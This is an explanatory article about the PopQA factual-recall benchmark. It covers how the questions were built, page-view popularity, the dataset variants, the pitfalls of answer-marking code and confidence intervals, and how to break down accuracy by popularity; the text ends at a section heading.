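# PopQA: measuring factual recall and hallucination on questions about little-known subjects

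## What PopQA asks and how its questions were made

PopQA is a set of about 14,000 short factual questions in English. Each asks for one fact about a person, place or work, such as who directed a film, what city someone was born in, or what the capital of a region is. Researchers put the questions to a language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word, and count the correct answers. The subjects range from famous to obscure, and each question includes a number indicating how famous its subject is. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced the set in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Akari Asai uploaded the data file to the hosting site Hugging Face on 22 December 2022, according to the history of akariasai's *PopQA* (2022).

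A language model learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights, until it predicts its training text well. Many facts in that text can then be recovered from the weights. For example, a model can complete "The capital of France is" without looking anything up. The facts it can state this way are its parametric knowledge. A closed-book test measures this knowledge by giving the model only the question, with no search engine or passage to read. The alternative is retrieval, where a system first fetches text, often from Wikipedia, and places it before the question. A poor closed-book score doesn't show how well the same model would do with a search tool. Mallen and colleagues argue against relying on the weights alone because facts stored there go out of date and storing a great many of them takes a prohibitively large model.

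A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer, but it often gives a wrong answer instead. When Mallen and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, who directed the Serbian film *The White Suit*, it named Sachin Kundalkar. The director is Lazar Ristovski. The reply was not worded as a guess. Such a false statement is called a hallucination, and newer models still produce them on PopQA. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini PopQA questions without special instructions. The model answered 97% of them, and about 53% of those answers were wrong.

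Models' wrong answers are not spread evenly across subjects, and Mallen and colleagues made PopQA because they suspected this. People read and write an enormous amount about a few subjects, and very little about each subject in the long tail. For example, the English Wikipedia article on Norway had 3,606,300 views in the year to June 2024, while the one on the administrative divisions of Moscow had 44. Both subjects appear in *SPINACH* (2024), a set of questions for testing systems that query databases. Mallen and colleagues hypothesised that models easily memorise facts that people often discuss on the web and may fail to capture the rest. To test this, they needed questions about subjects at every level of fame.

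### Why the older question sets would not do

Natural Questions, the obvious candidate, is a large collection of queries that people typed into Google. Its questions are mostly about well-known subjects, since people tend to search for things that many others also search for. Mallen and colleagues confirmed this by running TagMe, a program that links names in a text to Wikipedia articles, on the development portion of the set and looking up how popular the subjects were.

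That skew makes the set nearly useless for studying the effect of popularity, because the average score mostly reflects famous subjects and there are too few obscure ones to give a steady estimate. Real users also ask for the same kind of fact in dozens of ways, so it is hard to sort the questions by kind and then compare a famous film director with an obscure one. Earlier researchers had reported that larger models memorise many more facts, but Mallen and colleagues suspected that this result came partly from testing on popular subjects.

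EntityQuestions, a dataset that Sciavolino and colleagues published in 2021, came closer. They drew its facts from a database and used the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks to estimate how common a subject was, so it includes little-known subjects. But it does not record which database entry each question refers to, so Mallen and colleagues could use only the 82% of its questions where the subject's name matched exactly one entry. When they built PopQA, they kept the link between each question and its entry.

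### From a stored fact to a question

PopQA's questions are based on facts from Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. Wikidata stores facts as knowledge triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (George Rankin, occupation, politician). The authors wrote one question template by hand for each relation they chose. The template for occupation is "What is X's occupation?", and replacing X with the subject's name gives "What is George Rankin's occupation?" The triple's object, "politician", is the answer.

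A question can have more than one right answer. Mallen and colleagues accept any entity that Wikidata connects to the subject by the same relation, so if Wikidata listed a second occupation for Rankin, that would also count. The accepted strings, called gold answers, also include other names for the same thing. *MIRAGE*, a later benchmark for systems that look things up, reuses some PopQA questions, including "What is John Mayne's occupation?", for which the gold answers are "journalist", "journo" and "journalists".

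PopQA has 16 relations. These are the templates, with X for the subject:

| Relation | Question |
|---|---|
| director | Who was the director of X? |
| screenwriter | Who was the screenwriter for X? |
| producer | Who was the producer of X? |
| composer | Who was the composer of X? |
| author | Who is the author of X? |
| genre | What genre is X? |
| occupation | What is X's occupation? |
| place of birth | In what city was X born? |
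| father | Who is the father of X? |
| mother | Who is the mother of X? |
| religion | What is the religion of X? |
| sport | What sport does X play? |
| country | In what country is X? |
| capital | What is the capital of X? |
| capital of | What is X the capital of? |
| color | What color is X? |

Questions about the same relation share a fixed wording. A question about a blockbuster and one about a forgotten short film therefore differ only in the title, so a gap in accuracy between them cannot come from the phrasing. The researchers also tried other templates and found the results fairly robust. However, the questions lack context. The expected answer to "Who was the director of Black?" is Sanjay Leela Bhansali, but the question doesn't specify which *Black* is meant. No person wrote the individual questions, so an ambiguous name or an error in Wikidata can pass into the set.

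Each question sits in a record with 17 fields, which akariasai's *Dataset Card for PopQA* lists:

| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| `id` | number of the question |
| `subj`, `prop`, `obj` | the triple in words: subject, relation, object |
| `subj_id`, `prop_id`, `obj_id` | identifiers for the three parts of the triple |
| `s_aliases`, `o_aliases` | other names of the subject and of the object |
| `s_uri`, `o_uri` | Wikidata addresses of the two |
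| `s_wiki_title`, `o_wiki_title` | titles of their Wikipedia pages |
| `s_pop`, `o_pop` | monthly page views of the subject and of the object |
| `question` | the finished question |
| `possible_answers` | the gold answers |

In an ordinary closed-book test, the model receives only the `question` field. The tester needs `possible_answers` to mark the responses, and `prop` and `s_pop` to break down the score.

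PopQA has no training portion. All its records are in one file, `test.tsv`, according to the file list of akariasai's *PopQA*. Anyone who wants to tune a system on PopQA has to split the questions or make more by the same recipe. Mallen and colleagues split them for a system that looks things up only for subjects below a certain popularity. They chose the cut-offs on a random 75% of the questions, tested on the other 25%, and averaged over 100 such splits. *RPDR* (2026) made more questions. It took Wikidata triples whose subjects fell below a page-view limit, applied templates, and kept a question only if a keyword search of Wikipedia returned the answer in its top 1,000 passages. This produced about 86,000 new samples in the style of PopQA.

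### Page views as popularity

In writing about PopQA, "popularity" normally means the `s_pop` field, the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For a question about George Rankin's occupation, `s_pop` counts views of Rankin's page and does not measure how well known the answer, "politician", is.

Earlier researchers had mostly counted how often the answer appears in a model's training text, or how often the question and answer appear together. Mallen and colleagues instead wanted a quantity that anyone could look up from the question alone, which gives the subject and the relation but not the answer. A system could then decide, before the model replies, whether to rely on the model's weights or search for the answer.

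PopQA uses page views rather than word counts for practical reasons. Getting a subject's page-view count takes one request to Wikipedia. Counting its mentions properly in a training corpus of billions of words means working out which subject each use of an ambiguous name, such as "Black", refers to. That takes massive computation, and the shortcuts give noisy results. For GPT-3, counting mentions was impossible because OpenAI had not released the training text.

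Page views are only a stand-in for how much has been written about a subject, which is what a model learns from, and many people look up some subjects that few write about. Other researchers use incoming links, edits, page length or the number of Wikidata triples that mention a subject, all of which *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) lists as alternatives. The page-view figure in the file is also not updated, so an actor who was obscure in 2022 and has since become a star keeps the old number.

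The counts vary so widely that analysts usually work with their base-10 logarithm, where an increase of 1 means ten times the views. The article on Norway gets roughly 300,000 views a month, which is about 5.5 on this scale. The article on Moscow's divisions gets fewer than four views a month, which is about 0.6.

### Which facts got in

Wikidata contains far more obscure subjects than famous ones. Giving every triple an equal chance of selection would have left too few popular subjects to compare with the obscure ones, so PopQA's sampling gave popular subjects a higher chance.

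For each candidate triple they took a random number R, uniform between 0 and 1, and kept the triple only if

f > exp(8R − 6).

Here f is the frequency of the subject's names in an 800-megabyte random sample of C4, a large public collection of web text. The rule is easier to read as a probability. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides turns the condition into ln f > 8R − 6, which is the same as

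R < (6 + ln f) / 8.

Since R is uniform, the chance that it falls below a given value between 0 and 1 is that value. The chance of keeping a triple is therefore (6 + ln f)/8, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. This chance is 75% at f = 1, about 84% at f = 2 and about 95% at f = 5, and it reaches 100% at f ≈ 7.4. Below f = 1, it falls to 46% at f = 0.1 and 17% at f = 0.01, and reaches zero near f = 0.0025.

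The strength of the tilt depends on what f counts, which the paper leaves unclear. It describes f as an "exact match term frequency" and gives no unit. If f is a plain count of mentions, the rule depends mostly on whether the sample mentions a subject at all. A subject with no mentions is never included, because the right-hand side of the condition is always above zero. A subject with one mention has a 75% chance of being included, and one with eight or more is certain to be. The most famous subject in the world is therefore only a third more likely to be included than one mentioned once.

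Now suppose f is a rate, such as mentions per fixed amount of text. It can then take fractional values, and the chance rises smoothly over a more than thousandfold range of f, by about 29 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The constants fit this reading somewhat better, though that is only a hint. The threshold is below 1 whenever R is below 0.75, so if f were a whole-number count, three quarters of the random draws would have the same effect.

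On either reading, the chance of selection never falls as f rises, so PopQA holds a larger share of frequently mentioned subjects than Wikidata does. A subject whose names do not occur in the 800 megabytes also cannot appear, so PopQA leaves out the most obscure subjects in Wikidata.

The sampling frequency f also differs from the popularity in the `s_pop` field, because f counts text matches for a subject's name rather than page views. Every mention of the colour black counts towards a little-known film called *Black*, so the film can easily pass the filter with hardly any page views. This loose link between f and page views may be useful, since it lets through obscure subjects with common names.

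The authors also capped each relation at 2,000 triples to keep the set diverse. The cap limits the largest relations but doesn't add questions to the small ones. With 16 relations and about 14,000 questions, the average is under 900 per relation, so most relations must be well below the cap.

A model's overall PopQA accuracy is an average over a mix of subjects that the authors chose, and a different mix would give the same model a different score. GPT-3 answered about 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, which make up 28% of the set. This implies that it scored about 41% on the rest. If half of PopQA had come from the less popular group, GPT-3's overall score would have been about 30%. If nine tenths had, it would have been about 21%. None of these figures measures the share of the world's facts that GPT-3 could recall,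 or the share of its users' questions that it would answer correctly. The overall score is much more useful for comparing models on the same questions than for judging any one model.

### The versions in use

"The same questions" is a condition that published scores often fail to meet, because several versions of PopQA are in circulation.

Mallen and colleagues ran 14,282 questions through GPT-3, while the released file has 14,267. Copies of the full set are often listed with a rounded count that fits either number, such as the 14.3 thousand rows of Self-GRIT's *popqa_eval*. The 15-question difference can change an overall score by only about a tenth of a percentage point at most.

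Many papers that report "PopQA" results use only a subset of 1,399 questions, about a tenth of the full set. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this "long-tail subset" in *Self-RAG*, where they used it to test a model trained to decide when to fetch text. It contains the questions whose subjects have fewer than 100 page views a month.

Accounts of the cut-off disagree. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, a method for making a model query a database while it writes, describe the same 1,399 questions as having fewer than 100 *weekly* views, which would be about 430 a month. The correct limit is almost certainly 100 monthly views. Asai and colleagues defined the subset that way, Asai is also one of PopQA's makers, and the popularity fields in the released file hold monthly figures. Crespin and colleagues cite *Self-RAG* as their source for the subset, so the weekly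 figure seems to be a mistake.

Scores on this subset aren't directly comparable with scores on the whole of PopQA, which includes thousands of questions about well-known subjects that the subset leaves out. Asai and colleagues report 29.3% on the subset for ChatGPT without retrieval. GPT-3 scored 35% on the whole set, but its 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions is the nearer comparison. ChatGPT did a good deal better than that, on subjects that were if anything more obscure. The comparison is still only suggestive, because the two teams also worded their prompts differently.

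Even scores on the same 1,399 questions may not be directly comparable. Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous subject names with the titles of the corresponding Wikipedia pages and rephrased each question as a sentence for the model to complete. Qwen3 models then scored from 16.4% at 0.6 billion weights to 27.3% at 8 billion, with no database to query. Asai and colleagues had used the original names and found 14.7% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The larger Qwen3 model may have scored higher than Llama 2 partly because of better training, but the clearer names may also have helped. Wikipedia titles often include a qualifier in brackets, as in "Michael Shelley (mathematician)", which can give away the answer to a question about occupation.

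Other researchers have set the limit elsewhere, usually because they want to study how models use supplied text without interference from memorised answers. *Compressing Long Context for Enhancing RAG with AMR-based Concept Distillation* (2024) drops every subject with 500 or more monthly views, then keeps only the cases in which all the supplied documents contain the answer. The resulting sets range from 1,307 questions with two documents each to 66 questions with nine. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that accept very long inputs, keeps subjects with a popularity below 1,000 and evaluates on 600 examples. It places a passage containing the answer among many that do not, so its PopQA scores measure how well a model finds a fact in the input and are not comparable with closed-book results.

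## Asking the questions and marking the answers

Two testers can run the same model on PopQA and report different accuracies. Each has to choose a version of the dataset, write a prompt, choose a decoding method, clean up the model's replies, compare them with the gold answers and average the results. Some of these choices shift the score by a fraction of a point, others by more than twenty.

### The original procedure

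A run can use all 14,267 questions, the 1,399 about the least viewed subjects, or a random sample. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses the whole set with a plain prompt, "Q: … A:". For example, a model received "Q: What is George Rankin's occupation? A:" and continued the text. Longer instructions brought little improvement in early trials, and the authors worried that such instructions might suit one model better than another.

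The prompts for the open models, from the GPT-Neo and OPT families, contained 15 solved examples before the real question. The examples show the model that a bare name or word is enough. They were one random question, with its answer, from each of the 15 relations other than the real question's, so a model asked for an occupation can't copy a common one, such as "politician", from an example. The examples come from the test file because PopQA has no other file.

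GPT-3's prompts contained no examples, because adding 15 to each would have raised the cost of the planned runs from $275 to more than $3,000. GPT-3 scored 35% and the largest GPT-Neo model 25%, but their prompts were different, so the gap may not be due only to a difference in knowledge.

The script behind these runs is public. *Adaptive Retrieval* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) uses greedy decoding: the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the same prompt should give the same reply each time. The script stops the model after 15 tokens and keeps only the first line. These limits matter for a base model, which has only learned to continue text and may follow its answer with another "Q:".

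The script then marks the reply correct if it contains any gold answer as a substring. It looks for each gold answer as stored, in lower case, and with only the first letter capitalised, and makes no other changes to the answer or the reply. The only gold answer for Thomas McMurtry's occupation is "test pilot", so the script accepts "Test pilot" but rejects "Test Pilot".

The script's instructions include a command for reproducing the "zero-shot" experiments (those without examples), but the command leaves the number of examples at the default of 15. A true zero-shot run needs the extra setting `--n_examples 0`.

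### From marks to accuracy

Let cᵢ be 1 if the reply to question i passes and 0 if it fails. For N questions,

accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N.

N includes the questions that the model declined to answer, which count as 0.

A different draw of questions from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy, and a confidence interval estimates by how much. Mallen and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which behaves well even when the accuracy is close to 0 or 1. If p is the accuracy and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, then

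centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²) / (1 + z²/N).

Suppose a model answers 4,993 of the 14,267 questions correctly, so p = 0.350. The interval's centre is 0.350 and its half-width is 0.008, so it runs from 34.2% to 35.8%. ChatGPT's score of 29.3% on the 1,399-question subset corresponds to about 410 correct answers. The centre is then 0.294 and the half-width is 0.024, which gives an interval of 27.0% to 31.7%, roughly three times as wide as the one for the full set.

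Smaller samples give even less precise scores. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), a study of how to detect different kinds of hallucination, tested models on about 500 PopQA questions. GPT-4o scored 69.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 63.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals of about 65% to 73% and 59% to 68%.

Overlap doesn't settle which model is better, though, because both answered the same questions. McNemar's test takes this into account by counting only the questions that exactly one model got right. If the first model alone was right on b questions and the second alone on c, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84. Chauhan's two models differ by about 30 correct answers. If b were 60 and c were 30, the statistic would be 10, which is strong evidence of a real difference. If they were 150 and 120, it would be 3.3, which is not significant. The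 test requires both models' marks on every question, and published papers often give only the percentages.

Neither the interval nor the test covers errors in marking. Those don't shrink as the number of questions grows.

### How substring matching goes wrong

The gold answers for George Rankin's occupation are "politician", "political leader", "political figure", "polit." and "pol". The last is an informal word for a politician, but its letters also occur in "police officer" and "Polish", so either reply is marked correct. "I apologize, but I don't know" is also marked correct, because "apologize" contains "pol".

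In the copy of PopQA included in the *Ballast eval sets* on Hugging Face, the first 100 questions all ask about occupations, and 26 of them accept "pol" as an answer. Other gold answers can also appear inside unrelated words. "Chiropractor" contains "actor", and "ghostwriter" contains "host", which is one of the accepted answers for a radio presenter.

A reply can also pass by naming several things. When asked who produced the film *The Faculty*, GPT-3 named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez, and it passed because Rodriguez was the gold answer. That reply was reasonable, but the same rule rewards guessing. A model that replied "politician, actor and journalist" to each of those 100 occupation questions would pass 58 of them, even with no information about the people. The 15-token limit reduces this problem a little, since longer replies could include many more guesses.

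Correct answers can also be marked wrong because the lists of gold answers are incomplete. The list for James Cook has "sailor", "mariner" and five similar terms, but not "explorer" or "navigator". A model can call Edgar Allan Poe a journalist, a playwright or a poet, but it is marked wrong if it calls him a writer. The list for Tyler, the Creator includes "record producer", "actor" and "graphic designer" but leaves out "rapper". The lists also differ between similar people, so "musician" is accepted for the drummer Brendan Canty but not for the guitarist Robby Krieger.

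Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, chose PopQA partly because its synonyms lower the risk of marking a correct reply wrong. The synonyms do lower that risk, but each short one also adds a way for a wrong reply to be marked correct. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, report that longer replies are harder to match with a list of short phrases, so more correct replies are missed.

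The two kinds of error don't simply cancel out. If a is the true accuracy, m the share of correct replies that fail and w the share of wrong replies that pass, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)w.

Suppose 5% of correct answers are marked wrong (m) and 5% of wrong answers are marked correct (w). A model with a true accuracy of 20% then scores 19% + 4% = 23%, while one with a true accuracy of 70% scores 66.5% + 1.5% = 68%. Wrong answers marked correct raise the weaker model's score more because it gives more wrong answers. They also raise any model's score more on obscure subjects than on famous ones, so measured accuracy can fall less steeply than true accuracy as subjects become more obscure.

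### When the gold answers load as one string

A separate fault can make almost every reply pass if the marking code treats `possible_answers` as a list. In the released file, the field looks like a list but is a single string, including the brackets, quotation marks and commas. Hannibal046 reported this on the dataset's discussion page, in *type of `possible_answers` is string, not list*. Ten months later, akariasai's page still listed the report as open.

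Python loops over a string one character at a time. Rankin's question has five gold answers, but if the string that holds them isn't first converted to a list, the loop yields 71 characters, starting with a bracket, a quotation mark, "p", "o" and "l". A substring test then accepts any reply that contains one of these characters, which includes nearly every reply in English, even "I don't know".

The script by Mallen and colleagues avoids the problem by first converting the field with `json.loads(row.possible_answers)`. People who write their own marking code have to do the same.

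The symptom of this fault depends on the matching rule. With plain substring matching, accuracy is close to 100% for every model and relation, and it hardly falls for obscure subjects. It can reach exactly 100% if the code also removes punctuation, as Chauhan's does, because the opening bracket then becomes an empty string, which Python finds inside every reply, even an empty one. Chauhan's code must have received proper lists, since its scores ranged from 38% to 70%. With exact matching, accuracy falls to about zero, because hardly any reply is a single character.

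A tester can catch all of these errors in a minute by marking the reply "I don't know" against every question. A substring marker that works correctly gives a score near zero. The tester can also print the gold answers for one question and count them.

### Other ways to mark

Most alternatives start with normalisation, which removes differences that shouldn't matter. Chauhan converts the reply and the gold answers to lower case, then removes "a", "an", "the", punctuation and extra spaces, so "Test Pilot" passes. Accents remain, so a reply that leaves one out can still fail unless the list of gold answers has both spellings.

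Whole-word matching, the smallest change to the rule itself, requires the gold answer to appear as a separate word or phrase, so "pol" no longer matches "police". It takes almost no extra computation, but it rejects some harmless variations, such as "architects" for "architect", and doesn't address lists of guesses or missing synonyms.

Exact match requires the whole reply to equal a gold answer after normalisation. This stops a model from getting credit by listing several guesses, but it also marks a correct answer wrong if the model gives it in a sentence. Token F1, an older compromise, gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the gold answer, recall R is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the reply, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The tester compares the reply with each gold answer and keeps the highest score.

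The table applies these rules to some invented replies, using real gold answers from PopQA:

| Subject | Reply | Actually right? | Substring | Whole word | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Rankin | Politician | yes | pass | pass | pass | 1.00 |
| George Rankin | Police officer | no | pass | fail | fail | 0.00 |
| George Rankin | Politician, actor and journalist | a guess | pass | pass | fail | 0.40 |
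| Tor Aulin | Tor Aulin was a Swedish composer | yes | pass | pass | fail | 0.33 |
| Thomas McMurtry | Airline pilot | no | fail | fail | fail | 0.50 |
| James Cook | Explorer | yes | fail | fail | fail | 0.00 |

Token F1 scores the wrong answer about McMurtry higher than the correct one about Aulin. That makes it a poor choice for PopQA, where most answers are one or two words long.

Exact match can give a much lower score than a looser rule. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) marked the same model both ways. Under the looser rule, a second model picked out a single answer from the reply, and the marker checked whether that answer contained a gold answer. They added the picking step because a model could otherwise raise its score by making many guesses. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 36.5% by exact match and 60.1%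 by the looser rule on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 6.0% and 30.7% on Natural Questions.

Ma and Hewitt then trained the model on TriviaQA questions, giving a full reward for an exact match and half for a reply that contained the answer. Its exact-match score rose by 27.1 points, but its score by the looser rule rose by only 9.9. Much of what looked like a gain in knowledge therefore came from the model answering more briefly. The same could happen on PopQA when a tester compares a model trained to give short answers with one that isn't.

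The most flexible method is to have another language model judge the reply. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of little-known facts, uses GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge. It gives the judge the question, the gold answers and the reply, and tells it to compare meanings without using outside knowledge. Such a judge should reject "police officer" when the gold answer is "politician". It has less reason to accept "rapper" for Tyler, the Creator, since none of the gold answers means that. A judge allowed to use its own knowledge could accept "rapper", but might also accept false claims about people it knows little about.

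Judging costs one more model call per question, which means over 14,000 calls for the full set. The judge can also change when its maker updates it. Measured agreement with people is fairly high, though it varies:

- *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.937 between a Llama-3.1-70B judge and a person on 500 answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. If half the answers were correct, 0.937 would mean that the two disagreed on about 16 of the 500.
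- *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) puts its judge's accuracy on short answers at about 92%. The same error rate on all of PopQA would produce more than 1,100 wrong verdicts.
- *LongRecall* (2025), which covers longer answers, found that people mostly accepted the matches in dispute and the judge models rejected them. If that also holds for short answers, judges tend to make scores slightly too low.

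None of these figures comes from PopQA. *Parallel Universes* scores PopQA answers by string matching and uses the judge only for its own questions.

Substring matching can work very well when replies are short. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) told its models to answer briefly, then checked 200 marks by hand and found no errors. The models gave only a name or place, and the wrong answers were completely different names or places. By the Wilson formula, finding no errors in 200 checks is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. The audit also provides little evidence about occupations, where "pol" and the missing synonyms cause marking errors. For PopQA, a sensible approach that takes little effort is to ask for short answers, match whole words, and read a sample of the replies where that rule and a judge disagree.

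### Prompts for chat models and reasoning models

The "Q: … A:" format suits a base model, but instruction-tuned models are trained on conversations and often answer in sentences that repeat the question. If the subject is Norman Crowther Hunt, Baron Crowther-Hunt, repeating his name can use up most of a 15-token limit before the model states his occupation. These models need a higher limit, an instruction to answer briefly, or examples formatted as a conversation.

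*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open chat models, keeps the 15 examples but puts each one in its own turn of the conversation, so that 15 questions with short answers come before the test question. It adds no instructions and uses greedy decoding.

Adding even a seemingly harmless instruction to the prompt can change the score a great deal. Zong and colleagues tested models on PopQA with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were right gives accuracy over all questions. With the instruction, this accuracy fell from about 45% to 23% for GPT-5 mini and from about 56% to 48% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 0.2% of the questions when given the instruction, so its accuracy was practically zero.

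The models had not lost any knowledge. When Zong and colleagues made GPT-5 mini guess on the questions it had declined, its correct answers came to about 48% of the total, slightly more than with the plain prompt. The hallucination rate is the measure for judging whether declining is good behaviour. A tester measuring only accuracy has to decide whether the prompt should allow declining, and report that choice.

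Models that write out a chain of thought before answering also need a higher token limit. GPT-OSS-20B's chain of thought averages 94 tokens in the tests by Ma and Hewitt, so a 15-token limit would cut it off before it gave any answer. The marker must also look only at the final answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that these chains often list candidate answers, so substring matching on the whole text would reward the model for options it considered and rejected.

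Reasoning is still closed-book if the model has no search tool, but it brings out more of what the model knows. Ma and Hewitt measured this by forcing models to leave the reasoning part empty. These are their scores by the looser rule:

| Model | TriviaQA, no reasoning | TriviaQA, reasoning | Natural Questions, no reasoning | Natural Questions, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 60.1% | 24.6% | 30.7% |
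| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4% | 55.1% | 23.1% | 28.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% |

When reasoning was already on, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores by another 0.8 points on average. GPT-5.2's score rose from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions.

Gekhman and colleagues tested questions closer to PopQA's. They took 1,000 questions about four relations with many possible answers from EntityQuestions, which also uses templates to turn Wikidata facts into questions. With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy was 45.7%. Replacing its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised accuracy to 55.4%, apparently because the extra tokens give the model more room to compute. Real reasoning helped more than the filler, and much of that extra benefit came from recalling related facts that led to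 the answer.

These experiments did not use PopQA, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. But PopQA resembles EntityQuestions, so a capable model would likely gain several points from reasoning. If an older model was tested without reasoning and a newer one with it, a higher score for the newer model is therefore not enough by itself to show that it has stored more facts.

### What to report

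Another person should be able to repeat the run from the written account. That takes more than the model's name and a percentage:

- the number of questions, the rule for choosing them, and the random seed if it was a sample;
- the exact model version, and whether the tester compressed its weights, as the authors did to fit the largest GPT-Neo and OPT models on their hardware;
- the full prompt, including any system instruction, the examples and whether they sit in separate turns;
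- whether search was off, whether reasoning was on, and whether the prompt invited the model to decline;
- the decoding method, the token limit and the part of the reply that the marker read. With random sampling, the account also needs the number of replies per question;
- the normalisation and matching code, or the judge's version and prompt;
- the number of correct replies, the total number of questions and the confidence interval.

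Named tasks in public test software cover much of this list. The software that accompanies *Tulu 3* lets others rerun the test behind a published score with a single command, and it saves the model's answer to each question. Saved answers are especially useful for PopQA, because anyone who distrusts a match on "pol" can mark them again without rerunning the model.

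## Accuracy by popularity, relation and model size

After marking every reply, a tester can break down PopQA accuracy by the subject's popularity and by relation. This takes little work but is easy to get wrong, because small groups of questions give unreliable percentages and some relations are much easier to guess than others.

### Accuracy in bins of page views

The usual first step is to group the questions into equal-width bins by the base-10 logarithm of `s_pop` and compute the accuracy in each bin. With bins one unit wide, subjects with 100 to 999 monthly views form one bin and subjects with 1,000 to 9,999 form the next. A log scale is appropriate because a hundred extra views double the count for a subject that had 100 but barely change it for one that had 100,000.

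Each popularity bin needs its own Wilson interval, and some intervals are very wide. Chauhan divided a sample of 499 PopQA questions into 45 about subjects with at least 10,000 monthly views, 115 about subjects with 100 or fewer, and 339 in between. If a model gets 36 of the 45 popular questions right, its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 89%. If it gets 46 of the 115 rare ones right, its accuracy is 40%, with an interval from about 32% to 49%. The gap between the two groups is clear, but a ten-point gap between two models on the popular group could easily be chance. With 1,300 questions in the bin, the margin around 80% would be about 2 points either way.

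*When Not to Trust Language Models* omits bins with fewer than 40 questions from its main plot of accuracy against popularity. In the plots for single relations, which have fewer questions, the minimum is only 5. If a model answers 3 of 5 questions correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 23% to 88%, so a dip or peak in one of these plots may be due to chance.

Chauhan's split also casts doubt on whether the widely used subset of 1,399 questions on subjects with fewer than 100 monthly views is complete. If it were, about 10% of a random sample of PopQA would fall under that limit, but 23% of Chauhan's sample does, which is far too many for chance. Either the sample was not random or the subset leaves out some rare subjects. Filtering on `s_pop` may therefore not reproduce the subset, so it is worth counting the resulting questions before comparing scores.

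Some researchers instead use bins with equal numbers of questions, such as fifths of the dataset. The confidence intervals then have similar widths, but "the least popular fifth" covers a different range of page views in each dataset.

### The correlation with popularity

A single number can summarise the trend across bins. The tester gives each question a 1 if the reply was correct and a 0 if not, and correlates these marks with log popularity. For a variable that takes only two values, the ordinary correlation coefficient reduces to

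r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p)).

M₁ is the mean log popularity of the questions the model got right, M₀ is the mean for the ones it got wrong, s is the standard deviation of log popularity over all the questions, and p is the accuracy.

The strongest correlation in the 2022 tests was roughly 0.4, for the GPT-3 version called davinci-003. The small GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights had about 0.1. With a correlation of 0.4 and p = 0.35, the formula gives a gap of 0.84 standard deviations between the two means. If one standard deviation were a factor of ten in page views, the subjects that the model got right would typically have about seven times the views of the ones it got wrong.

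A correlation of 0.4 is stronger than it sounds because r can't reach 1 here. If log popularity follows a bell curve and a model gets exactly the most popular 35% of questions right, r is only about 0.78, even though popularity fully determines which questions it gets right. For a model that gets only the top 10% right, the maximum is about 0.58. A small model's low correlation therefore comes partly from its low accuracy and doesn't prove that popularity affects its answers less.

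### Why each relation needs its own figure

Pooling all the questions can hide the effect of popularity or even reverse it. The table shows an invented model tested on 1,000 questions about countries and 1,000 about directors:

| Relation | Obscure subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| country | 630 of 900 right (70%) | 80 of 100 right (80%) |
| director | 10 of 200 right (5%) | 240 of 800 right (30%) |
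| both together | 640 of 1,100 right (58%) | 320 of 900 right (36%) |

Within each relation, the model is more accurate on popular subjects. When the relations are pooled, it appears much less accurate on them, because most of the obscure subjects are villages with an easy question and most of the popular ones are films with a hard question.

The simplest remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each relation. Mallen and colleagues did this and found a positive correlation for almost every relation. For plots that combine relations, they used relative popularity, which is a subject's log popularity minus the mean for its relation, divided by that relation's standard deviation. A value of 1 means that a subject is popular compared with others in its relation, such as a film compared with other films. This puts the relations on a common scale but doesn't correct for a different mix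 of relations in each bin, so the tester should still look at the separate plots for each relation.

Even within one relation, r can be misleading if the trend isn't a straight line. EntityQuestions, an older dataset built from Wikidata, has many questions about the capitals of very obscure places whose names contain the answer, such as the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", whose capital is Marseille. Accuracy is therefore high for the most obscure places, falls in the middle and rises again for famous ones. The correlation is negative or positive depending on which half of the range has more questions. On PopQA the same relation has a fairly high positive correlation, and plotting accuracy by popularity bin would show the difference between the datasets.

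### Relations that a model can guess

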